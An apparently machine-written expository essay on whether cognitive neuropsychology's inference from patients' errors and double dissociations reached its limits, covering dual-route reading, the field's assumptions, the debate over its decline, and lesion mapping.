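# Whether error-based inference in cognitive neuropsychology reached its limits

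## How does cognitive neuropsychology infer the structure of the mind from errors?

Cognitive neuropsychology is a branch of cognitive psychology that studies people with brain damage to learn how the undamaged mind works. A stroke or head wound often takes away one ability and spares another that looks closely related. Someone may lose the ability to read unfamiliar words aloud but still read familiar ones, or stop forming lasting memories but still repeat a string of six digits without trouble. Cognitive neuropsychologists treat these patterns, and the mistakes patients make, as clues to the normal mind's processing components and the routes between them. They call this arrangement the functional architecture of the mind, and they describe it without reference to where in the brain anything happens. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) quotes Max Coltheart, one of the field's leading theorists,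 on this point: "cognitive neuropsychology is about the mind, while neuropsychology is about the brain."

In 1984, in the first issue of the journal *Cognitive Neuropsychology*, Coltheart gave the field two aims. The first was to test models of normal cognition by how well they explain the precise performance of people with cognitive disorders. The second was to use such models to work out what has gone wrong in a given patient and what remains intact. The first aim is more ambitious and has drawn most of the debate, including the charge that the approach eventually stalled.

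### From the diagram-makers to the journal

Neurologists were inferring the structure of the mind from errors before the method was called cognitive neuropsychology. In the nineteenth century, Paul Broca described patients with damage towards the front of the left hemisphere who had more trouble producing speech than understanding it. Karl Wernicke described patients with damage further back who had the opposite trouble. Ludwig Lichtheim combined the two findings in a simple processing model, with a store for the sounds of words, a store for the movements of speech and a pathway between them. In 1891, Jules Dejerine added a store of visual word images. Damage to that store was supposed to disturb reading but leave speech and writing largely intact (Price, 2018, *The evolution of cognitive models*).

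Later writers called these neurologists the diagram-makers. In *Cognitive Neuropsychology twenty years on*, Caramazza and Coltheart (2006) argue that the diagrams did well as accounts of the mind, and that they resemble simplified versions of diagrams researchers still defend. But they judge that the diagrams failed as accounts of the brain, because nobody managed to locate the hypothesised components in the cortex. This failure left the approach open to an attack by the neurologist Henry Head in 1926. By then behaviourism, which restricted psychology to observable behaviour, had made talk of inner components disreputable, and the approach almost disappeared for half a century.

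The approach came back after the 1950s, when psychologists again began to describe the mind as a system that processes information. John Marshall and Freda Newcombe published papers on reading after brain injury in 1966 and 1973, and Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington published one on memory in 1970. The first conference devoted to the subject met at Oxford in 1979, and the journal *Cognitive Neuropsychology* followed in 1984.

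The revived field set brain anatomy aside. According to Price, researchers had found the link between the site of a lesion (damage to part of the brain) and the resulting deficit too inconsistent from patient to patient, and until the 1990s scans were rarely sharp enough to separate the relevant regions. She gives the example of two patients with damage to the left angular gyrus. One had difficulty reading and writing, while the other, whose lesion was slightly larger, read without impairment. Researchers therefore drew diagrams of the mind alone. These box-and-arrow models show the components of a functional architecture and the routes between them, but not how a component computes its output.

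Shallice and Warrington's memory patient, KF, shows how such a diagram could be useful. In the 1960s most theorists held that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. A famous earlier patient, HM, fitted this theory. After surgeons removed parts of the temporal lobe on both sides of his brain, he could no longer store new events, but he could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards. The theory could explain this as damage beyond an intact short-term store. KF, who had suffered a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned pairs of words as well as anyone. If information could reach long-term memory only through the short-term store, he should have learned almost nothing. Shallice later admitted that when Warrington first suggested this reading of the case, he replied that it was "theoretically impossible". Opinion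 moved towards models in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store for spoken material.

KF's score mattered because a respected theory excluded it. A patient who merely does badly at something tells a theorist very little.

### Association, dissociation and double dissociation

In an association, a patient does badly on two tasks. In a dissociation, a patient does badly on one task and much better, or normally, on another. A double dissociation requires two patients with opposite dissociations on the same two tasks. For example, HM kept short-term memory but lost the ability to form long-term memories, and KF showed the reverse.

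When Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term double dissociation in 1955, he also required the two patients to have lesions in different places, because he was asking which parts of the brain do what. Cognitive neuropsychologists dropped this requirement because they were asking about components of the mind.

Neuropsychologists rank the three patterns by how much each can support, for reasons Davies sets out. An association is weak evidence that two tasks share a component, since one stroke can destroy two separate components that are close together in the brain. A dissociation in a single patient is weak evidence for separate components, because one task may simply be harder than the other. Shallice's example is a patient who reads common words but fails on rare ones. Rare words are harder to read, so a damaged reading system fails on them first, and the pattern gives no reason to conclude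 that the mind has a separate system for each kind of word. Difficulty alone does not easily explain a double dissociation, in which a second patient shows the reverse pattern. If the first patient failed a task because it was harder, the second patient should not pass that task while failing the easier one.

That reasoning made the double dissociation the most valued kind of evidence in the field. Davies insists that it supports an inference to the best available explanation, never a proof. Researchers separately dispute how many rival explanations a double dissociation leaves open.

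If researchers call a score normal when it lies within two standard deviations of the average for healthy people, a patient could score just inside that limit on one task and just outside it on another. The patient would then count as showing a dissociation even though the two scores barely differ. John Crawford and colleagues therefore proposed in 2003 that the difference between the two scores must also be statistically significant.

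### Two routes from print to speech

Researchers have developed this style of inference most fully for reading aloud, helped by the irregularity of English spelling. Most words, such as "mint", follow the usual spelling rules. Exception words such as "pint" and "yacht" break them, so a reader who has never seen these words will probably mispronounce them. Invented words such as "shup" or "slint" are new to everyone, but any fluent reader can pronounce them at once.

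A reader could turn print into speech in two ways. In the lexical route, the reader recognises the whole string of letters and retrieves a stored pronunciation. This fails on "shup" because the mind has no entry for it. In the non-lexical route, the reader builds a pronunciation piece by piece from general knowledge of which letters go with which sounds. This works for "shup" but gets "yacht" wrong, making it rhyme with "matched". According to the dual-route model, skilled readers have both routes.

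| Letter string | Lexical route alone | Non-lexical route alone |
|---|---|---|
| Regular word ("mint") | Correct | Correct |
| Exception word ("yacht") | Correct | Wrong: pronounced by the rules |
| Invented word ("shup") | No stored pronunciation | Correct |

The table also predicts how brain damage should affect reading. A patient who loses the lexical route should still read regular and invented words but mispronounce exception words. A patient who loses the non-lexical route should still read both kinds of real words but fail on invented ones. Marshall and Newcombe used this reasoning in 1973 to explain why some patients had more difficulty with words like "yacht" and others with strings like "shup". In their version, the route for known words ran through the word's meaning. Later versions added a direct link from a word's stored spelling to its stored pronunciation.

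Both patterns occur in the acquired dyslexias, reading disorders that brain damage causes in people who could previously read. Researchers call the first surface dyslexia and the second phonological dyslexia. Shillcock's *The dyslexias* gives figures for a well-known case of each. MP, whom Bub and colleagues described in 1985, read every invented word correctly but only 40 per cent of exception words. WB, whom Funnell described in 1983, read 93 of 100 nouns but only 2 of 20 invented words. WB could also name the letter "h" but could not give its sound, as one would expect of someone who had lost the knowledge of how letters map to sounds.

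The fit is good but imperfect. WB's 93 per cent is a score for nouns in general, so it is only indirect evidence about exception words, though a large deficit in reading them is unlikely unless the list contained very few. MP still read two exception words in five, so on the dual-route account the damage had weakened the lexical route but not destroyed it. Davies notes that no patient has ever shown either disorder in its extreme form, with one route gone and the other intact. Coltheart replies that the model describes which components exist, not how they are arranged in the brain, and that whether an injury can remove one without damaging the others depends on that arrangement.

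MP failed most often on rare exception words, and Shillcock points out that these are also the hardest for healthy readers. The dual-route account explains both facts by proposing that readers are slow to retrieve the stored pronunciation of a rare word, which leaves more time for the rule-based one to interfere. On this view, brain damage exaggerates a weakness that healthy readers already have. That gives some support to drawing conclusions about healthy people from patients.

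### The kind of mistake as evidence

Patients' wrong answers often carry more information than their total scores. MP read "flood" as "flude" and "yacht" as "yatched". Coltheart, Masterson and colleagues (1983), in *Surface dyslexia*, reported two people who read "broad" as "brode" and "steak" as "steek". Psychologists call such errors regularisations. They are exactly the pronunciations that the spelling rules produce, which guessing or seeing the letters badly would not explain. The errors therefore identify the process that still works as well as the one that has failed.

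The same two people also took "soar" for a tool for cutting and "route" for part of a tree, apparently confusing them with "saw" and "root". A reader who went straight from spelling to meaning would have no reason to confuse these words, so the two must have first converted the print to sound and then looked up the meaning of the sound. One had acquired the disorder through brain damage and the other had never learned to read normally. Because they resembled each other so closely, Coltheart and colleagues argued that surface dyslexia can arise either way.

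WB made the opposite kind of error. When asked to read invented words, WB tended to say real words that looked similar, such as "comb" for "cobe", "spoon" for "ploon" and "fudge" for "fude". One would expect these errors from a reader who can draw on a stock of known words and little else.

Patients with a third disorder, deep dyslexia, look at a printed word and say a different word with a related meaning. Plaut and Shallice's *Deep dyslexia* (1993) gives examples such as "sleep" for "night", "scene" for "view" and "ocean" for "river". Georgetown University's guide to acquired reading disorders lists several kinds of substitution, including synonyms ("attorney" for "lawyer"), opposites ("cold" for "hot") and broader categories ("vegetable" for "celery").

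Marshall and Newcombe's patient GR, who had survived a missile wound to the left side of the brain, read "daughter" as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman". The accepted theory at the time was that people understand print by first turning it into sound. In Davies's reconstruction of the argument against this theory, GR cannot have been converting the letters to sounds, because "hangman" shares no speech sounds with "guilty". But the two words are related in meaning, so some of the meaning must have got through. There must therefore be a way to get from print to meaning without going through sound. When Newcombe first told Marshall about errors of this type, he said they were impossible and that she must be mistaken, much as Shallice had reacted to KF.

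Deep dyslexia also shows how messy such evidence can be. Patients make visual errors as well ("sandals" for "scandal"), swap small grammatical words ("and" for "was"), read concrete words better than abstract ones, and can hardly read invented words at all. Occasionally they seem to combine two errors, as when GR read "sympathy" as "orchestra", presumably by way of "symphony". By 1987 researchers had described or cited at least thirty-five cases, with a remarkably uniform set of symptoms. A box-and-arrow model does not obviously explain why a person who confuses "river" with "ocean" should also confuse "scandal" with "sandals". The set of symptoms does vary somewhat, since Plaut and Shallice mention three patients who made semantic errors but few or no visual ones.

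One kind of error can also have more than one cause. Price cites work by Caramazza and Hillis in 1990 which found that semantic errors in reading and naming need not come from damage to the same process. The patient may have lost part of a word's meaning, or may know the meaning but pick the wrong spoken word. Researchers need other tests to tell which, such as checking whether the patient understands the word when someone else says it.

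With enough errors from one patient, some researchers have also inferred what a component contains. Alfonso Caramazza and Gabriele Miceli studied LB, a man whose brain damage had impaired his spelling. When LB substituted one letter for another or swapped two letters in a word, consonants replaced only consonants and vowels replaced only vowels. Caramazza and Miceli inferred that the mental representation used in spelling marks each letter as a consonant or a vowel, in addition to recording which letters occur and in what order. They could not have inferred this from a count of correct and incorrect words. Shallice had suggested in 1988 that data from patients were too noisy to support claims more detailed than a box-and-arrow diagram of components. Caramazza and Coltheart offer LB as a counterexample and note that later studies have widely confirmed the conclusion.

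### The four assumptions

All of these inferences rest on assumptions about how minds are built and how damage changes them. Caramazza made these assumptions explicit in a 1984 paper and in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems* (1986). Coltheart counts four. The first, fractionation, is that brain damage can impair one component of the mind and leave others working. The second, modularity, is that the mind consists of components that do their separate jobs more or less independently. The third, transparency, is that a damaged mind is the original mind with something missing or faulty, and contains no new components. The fourth, universality, is that all people without brain damage share the same functional architecture.

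The cases of MP and WB show why the inference needs these assumptions. If the two patients' reading systems had differed in design before their injuries, the two cases together would not be evidence about a single system. If WB's brain had responded to injury by building a new way of reading, WB's errors would be evidence only about that new system, not about anyone else's.

Coltheart (2017) concluded in *The assumptions of cognitive neuropsychology* that all four assumptions were still defensible after three decades. But Martha Farah has questioned whether the mind is as modular as the method requires, and Shallice has argued that universality overlooks real differences between people before their injuries. Defenders also mean different things by modularity. Coltheart accepts the philosopher Jerry Fodor's strong version, while Caramazza assumes only that the mind has parts.

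Fischer-Baum and Campana (2017) point out in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology* that standard brain-imaging studies, which average over groups of healthy volunteers, also assume modular components and a shared architecture. The special risk in work with patients therefore lies in the transparency assumption. Patients can start doing things differently without violating transparency, though the assumption is easily misread as ruling this out. For example, people with pure alexia, who can write but have great difficulty recognising written words, often learn to name the letters one at a time and identify the word from its spelling. This strategy is new but uses abilities they already had, so it is consistent with transparency.

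The four assumptions don't specify how a component works or where in the brain it is. Two techniques that spread through psychology in the 1980s and 1990s bear on those questions. A connectionist model is a computer simulation of a network of simple units, loosely inspired by neurons, that pass signals to one another through connections. The network learns the strengths of these connections from examples. Researchers can lesion it by deleting some units or connections, then compare its errors with those of patients. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in the brain's blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, while a person performs a task. It works on healthy volunteers as well as patients, so researchers no longer have to wait for an injury to connect a task with a part of the brain.

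## Did the field stall, or did researchers move elsewhere?

By the early 2000s connectionist modelling and brain imaging were well established, and some psychologists doubted whether they could still learn much from patients' errors. In 2004 Trevor Harley asked in the journal *Cognitive Neuropsychology* whether the field had a future, and came to a rather negative conclusion. Wilson had already asked the same question in *Does cognitive neuropsychology have a future?* (1991), when the journal was seven years old.

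Harley directed his doubts at single-case studies, in which researchers test one patient intensively and analyse that patient's results separately. In his reply, *Reconnecting Cognitive Neuropsychology*, Lambon Ralph (2004) wrote that progress in this kind of work had come to mean collecting fascinating patients and matching their dissociations to ever more detailed box-and-arrow diagrams. He thought this left open how the boxes and arrows work, and whether researchers who knew that would still have to add a box for every new dissociation.

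Lambon Ralph was more hopeful than Harley because he expected computer models, series of patients and brain imaging, used together, to answer those questions. Harley repeated the complaint that computer models are flexible enough to fit any data, and argued that knowing where a lesion lies does little to constrain a theory of the mind.

### A quarrel about aims

The best-known version of the charge came from two insiders, Karalyn Patterson and David Plaut. Patterson had edited the proceedings of the 1979 Oxford conference with Coltheart and Marshall, and Plaut had worked with Shallice on deep dyslexia. Their 2009 paper, *Shallow Draughts Intoxicate the Brain*, took its title from Alexander Pope's lines on the danger of a little learning. In it, they judged that three or four decades of research had produced a catalogue of highly selective deficits but relatively little understanding of "how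 the brain accomplishes its cognitive business".

Patterson and Plaut blamed the field's limited progress on three choices. Researchers studied patients one at a time, treated dissociations as the most important evidence, and tried to map the functional architecture rather than work out how its components operate. Patterson and Plaut suspected that an excessive belief in modularity lay behind all three. They preferred to assume that the parts of the mind work in parallel and continually influence one another. They also recommended computational modelling, because building a working model requires specifying its representations and processes.

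Coltheart (2010), in *Lessons From Cognitive Neuropsychology for Cognitive Science*, conceded that the field might well have revealed very little about the brain, but considered this unimportant because its main aim was to learn about the mind. To show that this was the aim, he quoted leading figures at length and analysed the subjects of articles in *Cognitive Neuropsychology*. He argued that Patterson and Plaut had not considered that aim, so they had no grounds for calling the field unsuccessful or its methods flawed. As evidence of success, he cited a set of reviews from 2006. These reviews are hardly independent, because they had appeared under his and Caramazza's names and the two men had founded the journal.

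In their rejoinder, Patterson and Plaut accepted Coltheart's description of what the field had been doing. But they argued that researchers now knew enough about the brain that studying the mind without it was unwise, and that doing so kept the field isolated. They ended by alluding to Shallice, who had written in 1988 that psychologists could manage without reliable information about lesions, mainly because they could not get it. Shallice had added that the situation might change, and Patterson and Plaut wrote that it had.

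Coltheart's reply answers only part of the complaint. If the field never set out to explain the brain, it did not fail by leaving the brain unexplained. But a diagram that names a component without specifying how it works is also an incomplete account of the mind, and that objection does not depend on brain imaging. In their rejoinder, Patterson and Plaut restated their original charge as one of "limited impact on cognitive science", which is harder to sustain. Lambon Ralph, who shared their views on method, had written in 2004 that the field had undoubtedly made major contributions to cognitive theory, citing the early patient studies that led to major revisions in theories of memory and reading.

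### As unique as snowflakes

The preference for studying single patients rests partly on the number of ways patients can differ. Researchers had reported so many varieties of hemispatial neglect, a disorder in which patients fail to notice one side of space, that Laurel Buxbaum wondered whether each patient might be as unique as a snowflake. Caramazza and Coltheart borrow her comparison and believe it holds for every disorder the field has examined closely.

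Their main example is Broca's aphasia, a language disorder in which speech is halting and lacking in grammar. In 1976 Caramazza and Edgar Zurif attributed it to damage in a single system that people use to both understand and construct sentences. Researchers then found that either ability could fail without the other. They also found that constructing sentences involves separate abilities, since some patients had trouble with small grammatical words but not with prefixes and suffixes, and others had the opposite problem.

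Caramazza and Coltheart then generalise to a model of a mental ability with *n* components and *m* routes between them, where brain damage can impair each component or route independently. Each is either intact or impaired, so there are 2^(m+n) possible patterns. With 10 components and 10 routes there are 1,048,576, including the pattern with no damage. They put the chance that two successive patients show the same pattern at 1 in 2^(m+n), or about one in a million in this example. Since they hold that only patients with identical patterns can be treated as a group, they conclude that group studies are impractical and that researchers should analyse each patient alone.

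If every patient is unique, researchers need some other basis for general conclusions. Caramazza and Coltheart base them on the universality assumption, which allows one patient to refute a theory about everyone. In the same way, a single snow crystal with 5 sides would refute a theory that snow crystals have only 3, 6 or 12.

The figure of one in a million assumes, without saying so, that all the patterns are equally likely. For that to be true, each part must have an even chance of being damaged, independently of the others. The average patient would then have damage to 10 of the 20 parts, and only about 1 patient in 52,000 would have damage to exactly one. A field that depends on highly selective deficits would almost never find a suitable patient.

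If an injury instead has a 1 in 10 chance of impairing each part, still independently, two patients match on any given part with probability 0.1² + 0.9², or 0.82. Raising this to the twentieth power, and leaving out people with no damage, gives a chance of about 1 in 190 that two patients match exactly. That is more than 5,000 times the original figure. Any departure from equal likelihood makes a match more probable, so 1 in 2^(m+n) is the lowest possible chance.

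Real injuries depart further, because they do not damage the parts independently. The review *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology* (Silveri, 2025) explains that the edges of a stroke depend on the blood vessels, which do not follow functional boundaries. Strokes also tend to spare some regions, such as the tip of the left temporal lobe. Degenerative diseases are even less random, since each tends to spread through a particular network. If all patterns of damage were equally likely, the many similar cases of deep dyslexia would be a remarkable coincidence.

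This weakens the arithmetic more than the case for studying individuals closely. Damage also varies in degree, which a count of intact and impaired parts ignores, and this variation makes exact matches rarer. Silveri herself regards it as practically impossible for two strokes to produce identical damage. Caramazza and Coltheart can also point out that researchers who studied deep dyslexia more closely found different kinds of it. But researchers then have to test patients with a given disorder to find out whether they are similar enough to compare, because this can't be worked out in advance from the formula. In any case, critics doubt that patients must be identical for researchers to learn from a series of them.

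The two sides also disagree about whether it is progress to keep dividing disorders into narrower ones. Caramazza and Coltheart regard studies of small groups with a shared syndrome as preliminary work, and think a field matures when it replaces them with studies of single symptoms. To their critics, this process looks endless. In *Finite case series or infinite single-case studies?*, Lambon Ralph, Patterson and Plaut (2011) attribute this worry to Eleanor Saffran, who had published many single-case studies herself but feared that an unending series of them would never form a coherent body of knowledge. Lambon Ralph and colleagues recall that in the early days, specialists at a meeting could call out a patient's initials and everyone would know the case. By 2011, nobody could remember all the cases, or even read all the reports on a single disorder. When two reports seemed to conflict, the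 researchers had often used different tests, so it was hard to tell whether the findings really differed.

Subdivision counts as progress when it eliminates a theory. The first split in Broca's aphasia did so, because a single system for grammar could not explain patients who understood sentences but could not construct them. Caramazza and Coltheart ask which theories the later split between small words and word endings rules out, and leave the question open. Elkhonon Goldberg argues in *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy* that one striking dissociation proves that something exists, which matters a great deal if people had thought it impossible, but does not show that it is true of most people. KF's case was valuable because it was surprising in this way. As theories became more flexible and dissociations more familiar, fewer cases were.

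### How large was the decline?

Nobody in this debate denies that fewer researchers now work in the original style, but there are few good measurements of the decline. In *The Declining Influence of Cognitive Theorising*, Shallice (2009) made a rough count of the kind of model that cognitive neuropsychologists once published in large numbers. In 1989 and 1990, when he thought *Cognitive Neuropsychology* was at its most influential, it printed 41 papers and 28 models. In two 2008 issues of the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience*, which he took to be its modern counterpart, three of 27 papers contained a model he could class as cognitive. Shallice called this evidence "very flimsy", and rightly, because some of the gap may come from comparing two different journals. The count also measures a style of theorising, which could fade even if just as many people studied patients.

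Medina and Fischer-Baum (2017), in *Single-case cognitive neuropsychology in the age of big data*, see a clear decline in the use of the single-case approach since its peak. They cite *Method Matters* (Fellows, Heberlein and colleagues, 2005), an empirical study of impact in cognitive neuroscience. They also found that the neurology journal *Brain* stated it would not consider single-case studies. *Nature Neuroscience*, which compared meeting its standard to finding a talking pig, would accept only extremely rare ones.

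In 2006 the founders of the journal *Cognitive Neuropsychology* described its slight repositioning towards neuroscience, which they considered healthy. *Theoretical and methodological issues for twenty-first century cognitive neuropsychology* (Mahon and Costa, 2018) acknowledged that fewer researchers relied on the approach and explained that the journal had widened its scope in response. It now accepts studies of healthy people's brains if they advance a theory of cognition, as well as research whose main value is clinical. Mahon and Costa also wrote that the field's logic had not needed substantial revision since the 1980s. They meant this as praise, but a critic could cite it as evidence that the field stalled.

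### Why people left

Medina and Fischer-Baum think the reasons were mostly practical. It is hard to find people with brain damage who are willing to take part in a long study. Researchers must often design experiments for one person and spend months or years running them. Many patients are elderly and have heart or circulatory disease, and a second stroke can ruin the project. Even if everything goes well, the result is usually one publication. Junior researchers need many publications to get a permanent post, so they have good reason to choose quicker work.

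These difficulties cannot be the whole explanation, because patients were just as hard to study in the 1980s, when the field was flourishing. Since then, brain imaging has become a more attractive alternative. Medina and Fischer-Baum describe how the first researchers to link a mental process to a brain region published in prominent journals and collected many citations, which encouraged others to do the same for the next process. By 2017 there were imaging studies of Harry Potter and "Gangnam Style". Researchers who used brain data to decide between theories of cognition got less reward.

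Shallice reached a similar conclusion by elimination. He considered three intellectual reasons for the decline: later findings might have contradicted the old models, imaging might have proved incompatible with them, or better theories from biology might have replaced them. He rejected all three, though he admitted that he could not refute them in one article, and attributed the decline to social causes. Medicine and biology had the money and prestige for large projects, and imaging studies needed large teams whose members often knew little about one another's subjects. The teams had to publish quickly to keep their funding, so a typical early imaging paper reported one experiment and an intuitive interpretation. A good behavioural study, by contrast, contains several experiments, each answering a possible objection to the one before.

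Some of Shallice's social causes are intellectual failings. He complained that psychologists win fame by proposing new frameworks and belittling old ones, and so fail to build on existing work. His example was working memory, the system that holds information in mind during a task. In 1974 Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed a simple account with one controlling system and a few temporary stores. A book published in 1999 instead defined working memory in a long paragraph meant to satisfy all the main theorists. Shallice doubted that anyone in a neighbouring discipline could use that definition. If he is right, researchers had a reason to move elsewhere that was unrelated to grants.

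Caramazza has since conceded more than Coltheart did. In a 2022 seminar abstract, *What is Cognitive Neuropsychology Good For?*, he wrote that progress had been slow, enthusiasm had waned somewhat, and theorists were making less use of existing findings from patients to constrain new theories. He suggested that people may have expected too much from a field that must wait for accidents of nature and can seldom run controlled experiments. He still thought it offered a view of the mind that other methods could not easily match.

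His remark about new theories complicates the defence. Medina and Fischer-Baum argue that the field cannot have lost its usefulness, because its findings are still widely cited and regularly taught, but a finding can stay in textbooks for decades after it stops influencing research. The practical explanation accounts well for why people stopped doing single-case studies. It explains less easily why theorists paid less attention to the cases already published, which take very little effort to read.

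### Studying lesions without the single case

Research on brain damage did not shrink along with the single-case study. For *A hitchhiker's guide to lesion-behaviour mapping* (2017), de Haan and Karnath searched a medical database for studies published between 1995 and 2015 that used lesion analysis or lesion mapping. They found 181, and the annual number had risen steadily over the last ten years of that period. About two-thirds of them involved stroke patients.

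Researchers who use this method mark the damaged area on brain scans from many patients and adjust the scans to fit a common template. For each tiny cube of brain, they test whether damage there is associated with worse performance on the task. They need both patients who can do the task and patients who cannot. Without that comparison, a region might seem important merely because strokes often damage it.

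Researchers who do single-case studies of the original kind want to know which mental processes a person has lost, and they may not care where the lesion is. Those who map lesions want to know which parts of the brain a process depends on, and they usually take the name of the process for granted. The two approaches also suit testing at different times. De Haan and Karnath recommend testing people soon after a stroke, before the brain has reorganised, and cite a comparison in which only tests and scans from this early period identified the right regions precisely. A researcher who spends a year designing experiments for one patient will collect most of the data later.

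The 181 studies are therefore weak evidence that cognitive neuropsychology continued under another name. They average fewer than nine a year, while *Cognitive Neuropsychology* alone published about twenty papers a year at its peak. Two of the search terms were abbreviations for a technique from the early 2000s, so part of the rise reflects growing use of that technique. The search would also have missed most single-case studies, and neither count shows whether individual researchers moved from one method to the other.

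The numbers do show that scientists still value evidence from brain damage. Its main attraction, as Moore, Demeyere and colleagues explain in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* (2023), is that it can show that a task requires a particular region, whereas functional imaging of healthy people can show only that the region is involved. Fellows, Stark and colleagues had made the same argument in *Patient Registries in Cognitive Neuroscience* (2008), calling lesion studies a vital complement to imaging.

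Some projects are now very large. *Cognition disconnected*, a 2026 study of how general mental ability affects the link between lesions and deficits, included 473 patients from a registry in Iowa, each of whom had completed at least two-thirds of a set of 23 standard tests. No team could devise custom experiments for so many people, so studies this large lose much of the detail that made MP's or WB's errors informative.

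Other researchers overlay lesions on a map of connections in healthy brains to find the networks the damage may have disrupted. According to The Transmitter's *Overdue debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, use of this technique grew quickly before anyone seriously challenged it, and one of its leading users thinks the scrutiny was overdue. The newer ways of studying lesions therefore face methodological disputes too.

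### What patients went on to reveal

The most direct way to test whether the field stalled is to ask whether studies of patients kept changing what researchers believed. Defenders of the field often mention DF, a patient whom Melvyn Goodale and colleagues described in 1991. DF could not recognise an object's shape by sight, but her hand adjusted to it correctly when she reached out to grasp the object. Caramazza and Coltheart explain that researchers used her case to separate two uses of vision, one for recognising form and one for guiding movement. The case also led researchers to propose that part of the lateral occipital cortex, towards the back of the head, is crucial for consciously recognising form but unnecessary for guiding the hand.

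The case of DF is good evidence against Patterson and Plaut's claim that the field had revealed little about how the brain works, but weaker evidence that the field remained productive, because the first report on her appeared close to the journal's peak.

BL, a patient whom Daniel Dilks and colleagues described in 2007, is a better test. After brain damage, BL was blind in the upper left part of the visual field, and objects just outside the blind area looked severely stretched. Medina and Fischer-Baum describe how scans explained the distortion. The damage had cut the fibres that carry signals to the primary visual cortex, the first area of cortex to receive them, but left the cortex intact. When the researchers showed BL something in the lower left of the visual field, the whole primary visual cortex on the right side responded, whereas in healthy people only its upper part did. The region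 that had lost its normal input was now responding to objects next to the blind area, which fits BL's report that they looked taller than they were.

BL's case gave researchers evidence that an adult's visual cortex can reorganise, and a likely mechanism for the distortion. This suggests that single-case studies still had something to offer. But BL's description of the stretched objects could not have revealed the mechanism without the scans, so the result also supports Patterson and Plaut's advice to study the mind and brain together.

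Medina and Fischer-Baum give another example in which brain measurements added to a single-case study. In 2011, Marina Laganaro and colleagues reported on a person whose brain activity they had happened to record during picture naming before the person had a stroke. They tested the person again afterwards. The stroke had left this person struggling to retrieve the sounds of words. The largest changes in the electrical signals came between 250 and 450 milliseconds after a picture appeared, which is when speakers retrieve those sounds according to an existing theory. Cognitive neuropsychologists normally have to assume what a patient's mind was like before the injury, but these researchers had a recording of brain activity from before the stroke.

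People with severe aphasia have provided evidence on the much older question of whether thinking depends on language. In 2000 Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man who had lost nearly all use of grammar but could still reason about causes and about other people's false beliefs. In 2005 Varley and colleagues reported on three men with extensive damage to the language areas of the left hemisphere. The men could not use grammar to work out who did what to whom in a sentence, but they could solve arithmetic problems in which the order of the numbers or the position of brackets changed the answer.

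Some imaging studies had found activity in language regions while healthy people calculated, which might suggest that calculation relies on language. The three men's results show that adults can calculate without a working grammar, but not that a child could learn arithmetic without language, since all three had learned it long before their injuries. The sample was also small. Even so, the researchers needed only the old logic of dissociation to challenge a claim that many people found plausible.

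By 2025 the argument had shifted from whether to study patients to which ones to study. Silveri notes that some consider the single-case approach in decline, and credits it with giving rise to modern neuropsychology. She agrees with the critics that its practitioners built increasingly detailed models of the mind while learning much less about the brain. But she would still give evidence from patients priority over functional imaging in linking mental functions to parts of the brain.

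Silveri prefers evidence from degenerative diseases because they tend to damage the same networks in different people. This makes it easier to assemble comparable patients and to take seriously the deficits that regularly occur together. Her main example is semantic dementia, which mostly erodes knowledge of meaning. In 1975, Warrington described three patients who were gradually losing their knowledge of words and objects, starting with specific details, while their memory for events and much of their language survived. The disease typically damages the front of the temporal lobes, and later studies of people who had it led to an influential theory that this region combines what a person knows about a thing from sight, sound, movement and language. Strokes usually spare the tip of the left temporal lobe, so researchers who relied on stroke patients had long left it out of their accounts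 of language.

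## Does a double dissociation show two separate components?

Varley and colleagues relied on a dissociation to conclude that adults can calculate without grammar. Researchers trust this kind of inference most when another patient shows the opposite pattern. From the late 1980s, however, critics described systems that produce double dissociations when damaged, even though no part of them serves only one of the two tasks.

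How much these counterexamples weaken the inference depends on whether we treat it as a deductive rule or as an inference to the best explanation. Under a deductive rule, a double dissociation guarantees that each task has a component of its own, so any one of the many known counterexamples refutes the rule. If we are inferring the best explanation, we conclude only that separate components explain the two patients' performance better than the known alternatives do. A counterexample then adds a rival explanation that researchers have to weigh against the original.

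Davies argues that critics attack the rule that a double dissociation proves separate components, while practitioners use inference to the best explanation. He had difficulty finding any text in which a cognitive neuropsychologist clearly claims a special logic for the field, and he points out that nobody writes papers called "Reaction times don't mean much". But the rule had some basis in the field's own writing. Teuber wrote in 1955 that double dissociation was needed for "conclusive proof", and Shallice complained in 1988 that colleagues had begun to treat explanations by separate subsystems almost as if they followed logically.

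Even if the inference succeeds, it shows only that each task depends on something the other does not. The two tasks may share everything else. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, gives the example of one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another with the reverse allergy. Both foods go through the same digestive system, and their processing differs only in some chemical details, probably late in digestion. Similarly, the cases of HM and KF are compatible with a memory system of a hundred components, ninety-eight of which serve both short-term and long-term memory.

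### When one resource is enough

Neuropsychologists valued double dissociations because they seemed impossible to explain by one task being harder than the other. Shallice showed in 1988 that difficulty can explain some double dissociations but not others. Suppose a single component performs both tasks, damage reduces a resource it needs, and having more of that resource never makes anyone worse at either task. The scores of four imaginary patients show which double dissociations are possible under these assumptions.

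| Patient | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 60 |
| C | 90 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 70 |

Different amounts of damage to a single resource could produce the apparent double dissociation between patients A and B. A scores 90 on task 1 and 70 on task 2, while B scores 40 and 60, so each patient is 20 points better at a different task. But A scores higher than B on both tasks and may simply have more of the resource left. This explanation only requires the two tasks to respond differently to its loss. Between A's level of damage and B's, performance falls by 50 points on task 1 and 10 points on task 2.

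Patients C and D rule out this explanation, because C would have to have more of the resource than D to explain their results on task 1, but less to explain their results on task 2.

Researchers therefore have to compare the patients with each other on each task, as well as each patient's own two scores. Crawford's requirement that a patient's two scores differ by a statistically significant amount does not solve the problem, because A and B could both meet it without differing enough from each other on each task. Davies adds that it is not quite enough for each patient to score in the normal range on their better task, since the two patients might still hardly differ on one of the tasks.

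The pattern shown by A and B occurs in working models. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, cites a network by Joseph Devlin and colleagues that simulated the loss of knowledge about natural things and artefacts. As the damage increased, one kind of knowledge was more impaired at first and the other later.

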